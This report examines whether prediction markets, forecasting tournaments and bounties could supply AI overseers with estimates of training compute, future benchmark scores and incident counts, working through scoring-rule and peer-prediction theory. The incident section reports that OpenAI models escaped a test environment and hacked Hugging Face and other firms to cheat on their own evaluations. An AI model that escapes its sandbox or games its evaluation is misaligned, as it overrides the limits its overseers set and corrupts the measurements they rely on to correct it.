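# Prediction Markets, Forecasting Tournaments and Bounties as Sources of Technical Estimates for AI Oversight

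## What overseers need to estimate, and three ways to pay for answers

Prediction markets, forecasting tournaments and bounties are ways of paying outsiders for information. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on an outcome, and onlookers read the prices as estimates. In a forecasting tournament, people submit probabilities or ranges, and the organiser scores them once the answer is known. A bounty is a reward for whoever first delivers a specified finding, such as a software flaw or a tip.

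The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that market prices combine scattered knowledge better than a central planner can, and in 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars signed a statement in favour of prediction markets. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026), by a forecaster who shares their optimism, reports that the public exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi handle billions of dollars a month, but that about 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting and over 80% of Polymarket's is on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections.

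People who oversee AI, such as regulators, legislators and the researchers who advise them, want technical numbers that are expensive to produce. The question is whether outsiders, paid through prediction markets, forecasting tournaments or bounties, could supply them accurately and at a reasonable price.

### Three target quantities

A target quantity is the number an overseer wants, defined precisely enough that two people could agree on it. The first example is the training compute of a model whose developer discloses nothing. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and two important laws depend on it.

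The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

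SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review notes, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Companies' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now request information, request access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model withdrawn. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technology makes that necessary. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

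An official who enforces a compute threshold most needs to know the training compute of models whose developers don't disclose it. From outside, a developer that exceeds the threshold without disclosing it looks the same as one that is below it. SB 53 does little to help, because the transparency report it requires covers such things as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) could say only that outside analysts estimated that a few models exceeded 10^26 operations.

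Officials also need to estimate the score that the best model will reach at a future date on a given benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. Article 51 lets the Commission classify models by benchmarks as well as by compute and requires it to keep the benchmarks up to date. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definition of a frontier model still fits. Both bodies are writing rules for models that do not exist yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave the public exposed. A sound forecast of next year's scores would give officials a rough idea of how long they can safely wait.

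The remaining quantity is the number of AI incidents in a year. Legislators need it to judge whether trouble is growing, and agencies need it to decide how many investigators to hire. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of its kind. By 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal EU probes of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, over agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission had already asked both companies how many incidents had happened, among other things, according to Uuk (2026), in *The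 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It had to ask for the count even though it can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### Why the numbers are expensive

Part of the expense is the time of experts, who have to read the technical reports, work out what hardware a company owns and decide which of its statements to believe. Secrecy slows this work and leaves the estimate with a wide margin of error. The research institute Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, graded the figure "speculative", and thought the true value probably lay between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. California's threshold is within that range, so an official could not tell from the estimate whether the model was above or below it.

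Much of the difficulty with incidents lies in defining them. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the statute ties to more than 50 casualties or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did only modest damage, it could qualify only under the deception clause, and good lawyers could argue either side. They could also argue over whether agents that hacked four firms caused one incident or four. Europe has the same difficulty. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the EU's reporting duty depends entirely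 on what counts as a "serious incident".

### How each mechanism works

Kalshi runs a market called "Best AIs this week?", which uses the rankings of Arena, a website where people vote on models. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain company's model is on top when the week ends, and sells for 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 75% expects to gain 15 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. The price settles when nobody with money to spend thinks it is far wrong. If it settles at 70 cents, an onlooker can read that as a probability of about 70%.

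Each dollar that a well-informed trader wins comes from somebody else. Plenty of people will bet against informed traders on a football match, but there may be nobody to do so on the training compute of an obscure model. A sponsor then has to subsidize the market so that informed traders can profit.

In a tournament, no one has to lose money for others to earn it. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, marks one question as a good fit for a tournament: how many FLOP will the largest training run have used by a given date, such as 1 January 2028? One forecaster might give a range of 10^27 to 10^28, and another 3 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27. If the answer falls inside both ranges, the second forecaster earns more for giving the narrower one. If it falls only inside the wider range, the second forecaster is penalised for overconfidence.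 Organisers use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. They can also pool the forecasts, such as by taking the median.

A bounty pays for a delivered piece of work. The same list suggests bounties for good Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown figure from a few quantities that are easier to guess. One suggested estimate is of average yearly world spending on AI training up to 2040. The sponsor gets the calculation without waiting until 2040, but somebody has to judge its quality.

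Bounties run more smoothly when the submission contains the proof. For example, a regulator might offer €50,000 for the first authentic document showing how many chips trained a particular model, and for how long. Staff would check the document, multiply the two figures and pay. The most likely claimant is an insider, someone whose job lets them know or influence the answer. An engineer at the company could supply the document in an afternoon, but could be fired for doing so.

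### Who decides what the answer was

Each of these arrangements depends on resolution, the decision on which answer counts as correct. The resolver is the person, organisation or dataset that settles it. In the Kalshi example the resolver is Arena, and the essay in Asterisk reports that AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure, because it relies on votes rather than objective task scores. A price in that market could forecast the votes perfectly and still be of little use to a regulator who needs to know which model is most capable.

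How hard a question is to resolve depends mostly on whether it concerns a future event or a present hidden fact. The best score on a benchmark on 31 December 2027 is a future event. Anyone who waits will see it, provided the test is still in use and somebody runs the models on it. The training compute of a model already on sale is a hidden fact that a few engineers know but that may never become public. Next year's incident count is a mix of the two, because the incidents have not happened yet and those that nobody reports will stay hidden after the year ends.

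Organisers who want to ask about hidden facts anyway can appoint somebody to estimate the answer. *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best judgement where no other source exists. One of the paper's questions is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. According to the paper, China will probably not disclose the figure, so the council would make a good-faith guess. This gives organisers a number to score forecasts against, but forecasters then earn money by predicting the council's estimate, and they lose no money for a mistake that the council also makes.

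An official figure used to resolve a market can also differ from the quantity overseers want to estimate. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A market on the total in that report might resolve without dispute, but the total would leave out every incident that falls outside the statute's definition or that a developer failed to notice or report.

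### Four tests

Any source of estimates, paid crowds included, has to pass the same four tests: accuracy, cost, speed and resistance to abuse.

For probabilities, accuracy means in part that events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. For training compute, it means being within some factor of the truth, and how small that factor must be depends on how close the model is to a legal threshold. Heavy trading does not guarantee accuracy. In the Asterisk analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more. Thin markets can miss badly. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly COVID-19 questions that drew about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of these markets gave a 3% chance to a level of German cases that was then reached.

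The cost of an estimate includes the prize or subsidy, the hours spent writing the question and the resolver's time. It should also include any shifted burden, meaning work, expense or legal risk that the organiser has moved onto participants or reviewers. The engineer with the document is an extreme case of this. Trading volume is a poor guide to cost because the money passes between bettors. Markets on AI had drawn about $25 million in bets by the time of the Asterisk essay, but that figure does not show what a regulator would have to spend to get one usable answer.

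The clearest advantage of markets is speed, because prices can move within hours of news. When the Iran war escalated in March 2026, the Polymarket odds that inflation would reach 2.8% rose above 90% long before professional economists would have revised their figures. A tournament that reports in six months is little help to an official deciding whether to investigate a model next week.

Resistance to abuse matters more once officials act on an estimate. A company could then gain by pushing a market price below a threshold, and an employee could bet on a release date and help delay the release. Someone could also pressure whoever resolves the question.

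### The ordinary alternatives

Overseers can already get numbers by hiring analysts, and Epoch AI shows what good ones can do. Its staff searched recent releases from companies known to have enough hardware, the top of the benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. By mid-2025 they had found 33 models that they estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that they thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. Where developers had published too little, the analysts often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models of known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The results are free to use, so a market that needs a subsidy has a high standard to meet.

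But the analysts' workload is growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and that over 200 would by 2030. The EU unit with the new enforcement powers had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the Commission's AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

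The other alternative is to require disclosure by law. This ought to work better than any crowd for hidden facts, because the developer already has the number. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. But officials mostly have to take the company's word. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. California has much the same problem. Its outside audits are voluntary, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), although in September 2026 the governor ordered recommendations on making independent verification mandatory and expanding incident reporting. Outside researchers also cannot check the incident reports that developers file under SB 53,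 because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

An outside estimate could therefore be used to check what companies declare, if it were accurate enough near the threshold. Disclosure law is of little help in estimating next year's benchmark scores, since no company knows them yet. For those, the main alternative to a market or a tournament is a good analyst with a trend line.

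## Theory of paying for research when the answer can be checked

Markets and tournaments tie pay to accuracy, whereas a salaried analyst earns the same whether an estimate turns out right or wrong. Economists have worked out when tying pay to accuracy leads people to report their beliefs honestly and when it leads them to do research. A payment formula can get people to report exactly what they believe without giving them any reason to find anything out. Most of the theory assumes that somebody will eventually check the answer.

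### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an official asks how likely it is that any model will reach 90% on some benchmark by December, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 70%. The simplest formula would pay $100 times the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An honest report of 70% then earns $70 if a model gets there and $30 if none does, or $58 on average. A report of 100% earns $100 or nothing, which averages $70, so the formula rewards exaggeration.

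In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by their squared error. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, write the score as

S = 1 − (r − x)²

where r is the probability that the forecaster reports, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster who believes 70% now expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 from an honest report, 0.75 from a report of 90%, and 0.70 from a report of 100%. In general, someone who believes p and reports r gives up (r − p)² on average, so honesty always pays best, as a proper scoring rule requires.

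The statistician I. J. Good added the logarithmic rule in 1952:

S = a + b ln(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and the sponsor picks the constants a and b. With a = 0 and b = 1, the same forecaster expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 70% and −0.76 from reporting 90%. Penalties are unlimited, so anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens loses an infinite amount.

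Proper scoring rules also pay for research, though not very efficiently. If the sponsor multiplies the Brier score by $100, a forecaster who knows nothing can report 50% and be sure of $75. Research that points to the right answer 80% of the time raises the expected payment to $84. The forecaster will do the research only if it costs less than $9, and most of the sponsor's money goes on the $75 that the forecaster could have received without it.

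### Paying only for improvements

The economist Robin Hanson found a way to avoid paying people who know nothing. His method also addresses two other problems, described in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003). Scoring rules produce a separate estimate from each person, with no obvious way to combine them. Ordinary markets produce a single price, but they need somebody willing to bet against the expert, and on an obscure question there may be nobody.

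In Hanson's market scoring rule, the sponsor posts an opening estimate, and anyone can replace the current estimate with their own. Once the answer is known, each person receives the score of their own estimate minus the score of the one they replaced. Someone who made the estimate worse has to pay the difference. When these payments are added up, the scores of the intermediate estimates cancel, so the sponsor pays only the last estimate's score minus the first's, however many people took part.

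With the logarithmic rule, this works like a shop that always has contracts for sale. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the form that is easiest to program. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts that traders hold on outcome i, each of which pays $1 if i occurs. The shop keeps a running total,

C(q) = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b)

and a trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes. Prices therefore add up to 1, as probabilities do.

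The sponsor chooses b. With a larger b, traders must buy more contracts to move the price, and they earn more for moving it to the right place. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on a related market design, gives the sponsor's loss as b ln(closing price / opening price), where both prices are those of the true outcome. The closing price can't exceed 1, so if n outcomes open at equal prices of 1/n, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n. The maximum loss can be higher if the opening prices are unequal. For example, if an outcome opens at 0.10 and then occurs, the sponsor can lose up to 2.3b.

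### A market on 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a sponsor runs a yes/no market on whether a model's training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. The market opens at 50% with b = $5,000, so the sponsor can lose at most $5,000 × ln 2, or $3,466. An analyst can do research that gives the right answer 80% of the time.

If the research points to yes, the analyst buys 6,931 "yes" contracts, which brings the price to 80 cents. The price rises as the analyst buys, so the contracts cost $4,581 in total, or about 66 cents each. If the answer is yes, the analyst collects $6,931, for a profit of $2,350. If it is no, the analyst loses the $4,581. The expected profit is 0.8 × $2,350 − 0.2 × $4,581, or about $964.

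The sponsor expects to lose the same $964. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that this expected loss is b times the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500.

The analyst will do the research if it costs less than $964. If it costs more, nobody will do it, and the price will stay at 50% however honest the traders are. To make $10,000 of research worthwhile, the sponsor must set b to about $52,000 and accept a possible loss of about $36,000.

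These figures depend heavily on how conclusive the research is. The table shows what a sponsor would need in order to cover $10,000 of research at three levels of accuracy. The last column gives the most the analyst could lose on the contracts.

| Research is right | b needed | Sponsor's maximum loss | Analyst's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | $497,000 | $344,000 | $111,000 |
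| 80% of the time | $52,000 | $36,000 | $48,000 |
| 90% of the time | $27,000 | $19,000 | $44,000 |

This is a problem for anyone enforcing a compute threshold. Officials most need to know about models near the threshold, such as Claude Opus 4. Research on such a model may be expensive and still leave the yes/no question open, and in that case the market needs its largest subsidy.

To pay for $10,000 of research that is 80% accurate, a sponsor risks losing about $28,000 under the quadratic (Brier) rule, compared with $36,000 under the logarithmic rule. But Chen and Pennock prove that, within a broad class of automated markets with the same maximum loss, no market's price is harder to move than another's at every price level. The logarithmic rule also has an advantage when a sponsor has many linked questions. Hanson shows that a bet on one event conditional on a second leaves the probability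 of the second unchanged, and that adding combinations of events doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum expected cost.

The advantage of the market over paying an analyst $10,000 directly is that the sponsor doesn't need to know who is competent, because analysts who overrate themselves lose their own money.

### Why people may wait for someone else to pay

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all information if information costs money to acquire. If they did, anyone could learn the information from the price for free. People who had paid for research would earn nothing extra for it, so they would stop paying. In an ordinary market, the information can start to spread while the researcher is still buying, because other traders notice the price moving, guess the reason and buy too.

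A market scoring rule protects the first researcher better. The researcher can buy all the contracts in one trade, and copycats then find the price already at 80 cents. But the person who pays for research may still gain less from it than the next trader does. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) gives an example in which a contract is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 and two traders each hold a different clue to its value. Both at first expect 1.5. The first trader buys extra information and lowers the estimate to 1.2. The second can work out from that number and their own clue that the contract is worth 0, and moves the estimate there. Under the quadratic rule, the first trader earns 0.81 minus the cost of the information. The second earns 1.44 without buying any, so anyone who expects to be in the second trader's position has a good reason to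 wait.

The more hopeful result in the same paper is that the price converges to the truth in every equilibrium if information is cheap enough and the contract pays a different amount in every possible state of the world. A yes/no contract on 10^26 FLOP doesn't meet the second condition, because it pays the same amount for every figure on the same side of the line. Contracts like this can fail however cheap research becomes, if the traders' private knowledge is divided among them in an unlucky way. The failure is mild in the paper's example, where the price gets stuck close to certainty because one more check would earn a trader almost nothing. Still, a contract that pays according to the FLOP figure looks safer and would give officials more information. The paper's model also assumes that the traders' pooled knowledge would reveal the answer, which may well be false when the only people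 who know an AI model's training compute are forbidden to trade.

### Races and delays

Markets can also produce too much research. Gamblers pay "courtsiders" to sit at tennis matches and send back the score a few seconds ahead of the broadcast, and the US Open once ejected 20 spectators for doing it. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) uses this case to illustrate the effect of paying only the first person with a piece of news. The courtsiders make money, but the price would have been right a few seconds later without them.

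In their model, several traders can pay for a chance of finding the same answer, but only the first to report it earns anything. If each trader's chance rises in proportion to spending, the group can spend as much as the answer is worth. For example, suppose a finding would earn $10,000 and any competent analyst could produce it for $2,000. Five analysts might each spend $2,000 trying to find it first, for a total of $10,000, when the sponsor could have hired one of them directly for $2,000. The four who lose bear $8,000 of costs that never appear in the sponsor's accounts.

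Repeated research has some value if the researchers make different mistakes. In the 10^26 FLOP market with b = $5,000, a second analyst who is also right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would expect to earn about $632. When two such analysts agree, the probability that they are right rises to 94%. But analysts who study an undisclosed model mostly read the same few documents, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

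The largest profit could go to someone who does no research. Suppose the sponsor has set b at $52,000, the first analyst has moved the price to 80% or 20%, and the developer then publishes the true figure while the market is still open. Whoever reads the announcement first can expect to make about $26,000, compared with the $10,000 the analyst expected. A sponsor can avoid this by closing the market before any scheduled disclosure, but can't do much about a leak.

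Traders sometimes gain by withholding information. Schoenebeck and colleagues consider an event with a 2% starting probability and traders whose information is right 80% of the time. One positive report raises the probability only to about 8%, a second to 25% and a third to 57%. On average the third report earns the most, so a trader who expects to report first does better by waiting. Rare AI incidents are similar because they also have a low starting probability and several weak clues.

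The paper proposes two fixes. When there is a fixed deadline, the market pays each trader as if theirs had been the last report to arrive, which removes the reason to rush. When information loses value over time, the market pays each trader for the difference between its actual estimates and what they would have been without that trader's report. Both designs get people to spend the right amount on research, but only if traders report once, have equally good information and make independent errors. Analysts who share sources don't make independent errors.

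### Why a single prize rewards extreme forecasts

Most tournaments give prizes only to the top scorers, which can discourage honest forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, but a contestant for a single prize wants to maximise the chance of finishing first.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one question and two forecasters. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins the prize only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 91% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an even worse case. An event's true probability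 is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win.

People do exploit this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He told the site that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

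*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that forecasters can still gain by misreporting in a tournament with many questions, although organisers often assume that the problem fades. Weak forecasters exaggerate, while a forecaster who is far ahead can protect the lead by moving towards everyone else. In one case with at least 32 questions, a forecaster who knows that the true chances are 90% while all the others report about 50% does better to report 70%. The paper also finds that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and neither knows much about the other's forecasts.

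Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they find. Suppose 20 forecasters compete for $10,000 and one of them discovers a filing that shows how many chips a developer bought. Keeping the filing secret might make that person the favourite, but if they post it, all 20 can use it and the finder's chance of winning falls back towards one in 20. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus discouraged sharing in this way and rewarded distorted probabilities. They also found that the scoring rule of another site, Good Judgment Open, was not proper.

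Markets give traders little reason to explain their estimates, which matters to an official who may have to defend a decision in court. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of Hanson's market that pays for evidence as well as for better estimates, and still caps the sponsor's loss. The paper assumes that traders already have the evidence, so although the design encourages them to share research, the paper doesn't show that it would pay for new research.

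### Contests that reward honesty

The most direct fix is to pay every forecaster according to their score. Witkowski and colleagues note that organisers rarely do this outside laboratories, because one large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay out. Paying everyone also leaves less money for each forecaster. If each of 100 forecasters can earn at most $100 on a question, the research in the earlier Brier example is again worth only $9 to each.

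Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with one winner cannot always make honesty strictly the best policy unless it picks the winner partly at random. They propose a weighted lottery called ELF, in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser then raises that chance by 1/n times the gap between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others, or lowers it by that amount if the forecaster did worse.

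In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 49.9% of the time by reporting 91%. On a $10,000 prize, honesty therefore earns only about $60 more. Skill also earns little, because with 100 entrants and one question, even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time.

Over many questions, the organiser can hold a lottery on each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster will almost certainly win given enough questions, but the number needed may be very large. Frongillo and colleagues show that it grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, compared with log n for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest. For 100 forecasters, their formulas guarantee a near-best winner with 95% confidence after about 1,500 questions in the ordinary contest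 with honest forecasters and about 440,000 in the lottery version. These are cautious upper limits, but few tournaments on AI could include even 1,500 questions. The same paper offers a compromise that also uses randomness, keeps reports close to honest, and needs a number of questions that grows only in proportion to log n.

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has used either method, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners by chance. They propose scoring each forecaster against the best combination of the other forecasters' predictions, calculated once the results are known. This removes much of the luck without a lottery. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scores did, although the method's incentives are hard to analyse directly.

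An overseer who only wants the crowd's combined forecast may not need forecasters to report honestly. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasters exaggerate than when they are honest. Averages of honest forecasts tend not to be extreme enough, and exaggeration partly corrects this. But better ways of combining forecasts can make the same correction, and they work best when the forecasts are honest.

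### The assumptions that matter most

The worked example assumes that the analyst is risk-neutral and so cares only about the average outcome. With b at $52,000, an analyst who spends $10,000 on research ends up about $14,000 ahead four times in five and about $57,500 behind the rest of the time, for an average of zero. Most individuals would refuse that bet, or would buy fewer contracts and leave the price below 80%. A large trading firm could spread the risk over many markets, but it would need enough markets of this kind to justify hiring the staff.

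Hanson requires traders to deposit the most they could lose, so the analyst also needs about $47,500 in cash. If the question takes two years to resolve and the money could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the deposit costs the analyst $4,750 in lost interest. To cover both the research and the lost interest, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $99,000 and risk losing $69,000. Paying interest on deposits would solve most of this problem.

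The theory also assumes that traders care only about what they win in the market, which is not true of a company that could be fined for crossing a threshold.

For hidden facts, though, the assumption most likely to fail is that somebody will check the answer. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the developer's true figure comes out, and the sponsor cancels all trades if it doesn't. The analyst then gets paid only a quarter of the time, so to cover $10,000 of research, the sponsor has to set b at about $208,000 and could lose $144,000.

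## Theory of paying for estimates when the answer stays secret

A regulator could ask 50 analysts whether a secret model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but if the developer never disclosed the figure, the regulator could not score their answers.

Economists have proposed several substitutes for the missing answer, including other people's reports, evidence that participants submit, and checks on a random sample of questions. Researchers have tried some of these on real participants, but the papers that propose self-resolving markets and evidence markets, the two designs most like ordinary prediction markets, report no trials.

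### Peer prediction

The simplest approach is to pay two analysts when they agree. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain why this fails, using a product-rating example that applies equally well to compute. Suppose a model is equally likely to be above or below 10^26 FLOP, and two analysts each find a separate clue. Each clue points to "above" 85% of the time if the model is above the threshold and 45% of the time if it is below. An analyst whose clue points to "below" can calculate a 54% chance that the other's clue points to "above". If the regulator pays $100 for agreement, this analyst expects $54 from saying "above" and $46 from honestly saying "below".

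Under peer prediction, the regulator instead uses each analyst's report to calculate how likely the other analyst is to say "above". The probability is 71% if the first analyst says "above" and 54% if they say "below". The regulator then pays the first analyst using a proper scoring rule, such as $200 plus $100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it had calculated for the other analyst's actual report. The analyst with the "below" clue now expects about $131 from honesty and $125 from lying.

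But honesty pays best only if each analyst expects the other to be honest. If both always say "above", each always receives $166, compared with an average of $137 when both are honest. Neither has a reason to stop, because an analyst who switched to "below" would get $138. The regulator then pays more than it would for honest reports and learns nothing from the answers.

In 2014 Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, the workers coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, and they told the truth more often when they received a fixed payment. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that the task took almost no effort and that nobody had told the workers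 honesty was an equilibrium, so a real survey might do better.

The regulator also has to know the 85% and 45% figures to calculate the payments. It could estimate them from past reviews if the analysts were rating products, but it has little data for secret models, because the truth rarely comes out and nobody can count how often the clues were wrong. The method also assumes that the analysts agree on these figures, that their clues are independent once the truth is fixed, and that they have no stake in the answer apart from the payments.

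### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) presents a method that doesn't require the regulator to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers score highly if they turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and people also earn points for accurate predictions.

Suppose 1,000 analysts have clues like those in the previous example, and the model is below the threshold. About 550 of them have a "below" clue and expect 46% of the group to say "below", while the other 450 have an "above" clue and expect 29%. The average prediction is just under 40%, but 55% say "below", so that answer scores well. An analyst with a "below" clue has good reason to expect this, because the clue is evidence that "below" answers are more common than other people think. If everyone gives the same answer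 and predicts that everyone will, the answer is no more common than predicted and earns nothing.

The analysts must still start from the same beliefs about how clues relate to the truth, and the original method needs a large group. Witkowski and Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012.

The method has worked on real people, though on easier questions. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports an experiment in which participants were asked which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Participants could answer without doing any research, so the experiment shows that the method can discourage lying, but not that it can get somebody to spend a week studying a company's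 chip purchases.

More recent work also tries to make identical answers unprofitable. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, pays each participant for how much their answer improves an expert's predictions of the other answers. If everyone gives the same answer regardless of what they know, and the expert realises this, no answer improves the predictions, so nobody earns anything. The paper proves that no other equilibrium pays more on average than honesty.

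### Markets that settle on their last report

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) turns peer prediction into a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and each report one probability. The market has a small fixed chance of closing after each report, so nobody knows who will be last. It then uses the last report in place of the true outcome. A "yes" contract pays $1 or nothing in the logarithmic market described earlier, but here it pays the last trader's probability, so a last report of 90% makes each "yes" contract worth 90 cents.

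The analyst spent $4,581 on 6,931 "yes" contracts, moving the price from 50% to 80%. They would make $1,657 if the last report were 90% and lose $3,888 if it were 10%. The last report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the last trader has seen everyone else's reports as well as their own clue.

The danger is that traders can influence the report that determines their own pay. In the paper's example, the market starts at 50% and the first trader has a clue that puts the true chance at 49%, though a different clue would have put it at 99%. The second trader knows almost nothing and will mostly copy the first. Honestly reporting 49% gives the first trader a score of −0.693, but pretending to have the other clue and reporting 99% raises the score to −0.055, because the second trader believes the report.

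To prevent this, the market pays a flat fee to the last several traders and scores only the earlier ones. Each scored trader knows that several others will add their own information before the market closes, which weakens the effect of a lie. If every clue points to yes or no and is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula implies that six later traders are enough to make honesty the best strategy.

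A sponsor who doesn't know exactly what clues the traders have needs more later traders. For example, the sponsor might want to guarantee that no trader expects the final report to differ from their own belief by more than one percentage point. By the paper's formula, this takes 21 later traders if clues are right 80% of the time, and 149 if they are right 60% of the time. There may not be 149 people with independent information about a secret training run.

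The flat fees also weaken the incentive to do research. If the sponsor wants an average of 20 scored traders followed by 21 unscored ones, each trader has about a 40% chance of receiving only the flat fee, however good their report is.

Traders could still all repeat the same number, but then everyone after the first would earn nothing from the scoring rule. This protection depends on scoring everyone against the same final report. The paper also considers paying traders sooner, by scoring each against the report of the trader a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, traders can alternate between reports of 0% and 100%, and the sponsor's losses have no limit.

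The proof assumes that traders are rational and risk-neutral, start with the same beliefs, and have clues that are independent of one another given the true answer. The last assumption is doubtful when analysts share sources. If a widely read leak is wrong, the final report will probably be wrong too, and the market will pay the people who believed the leak. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of research to future work and say the most important next step is testing with people.

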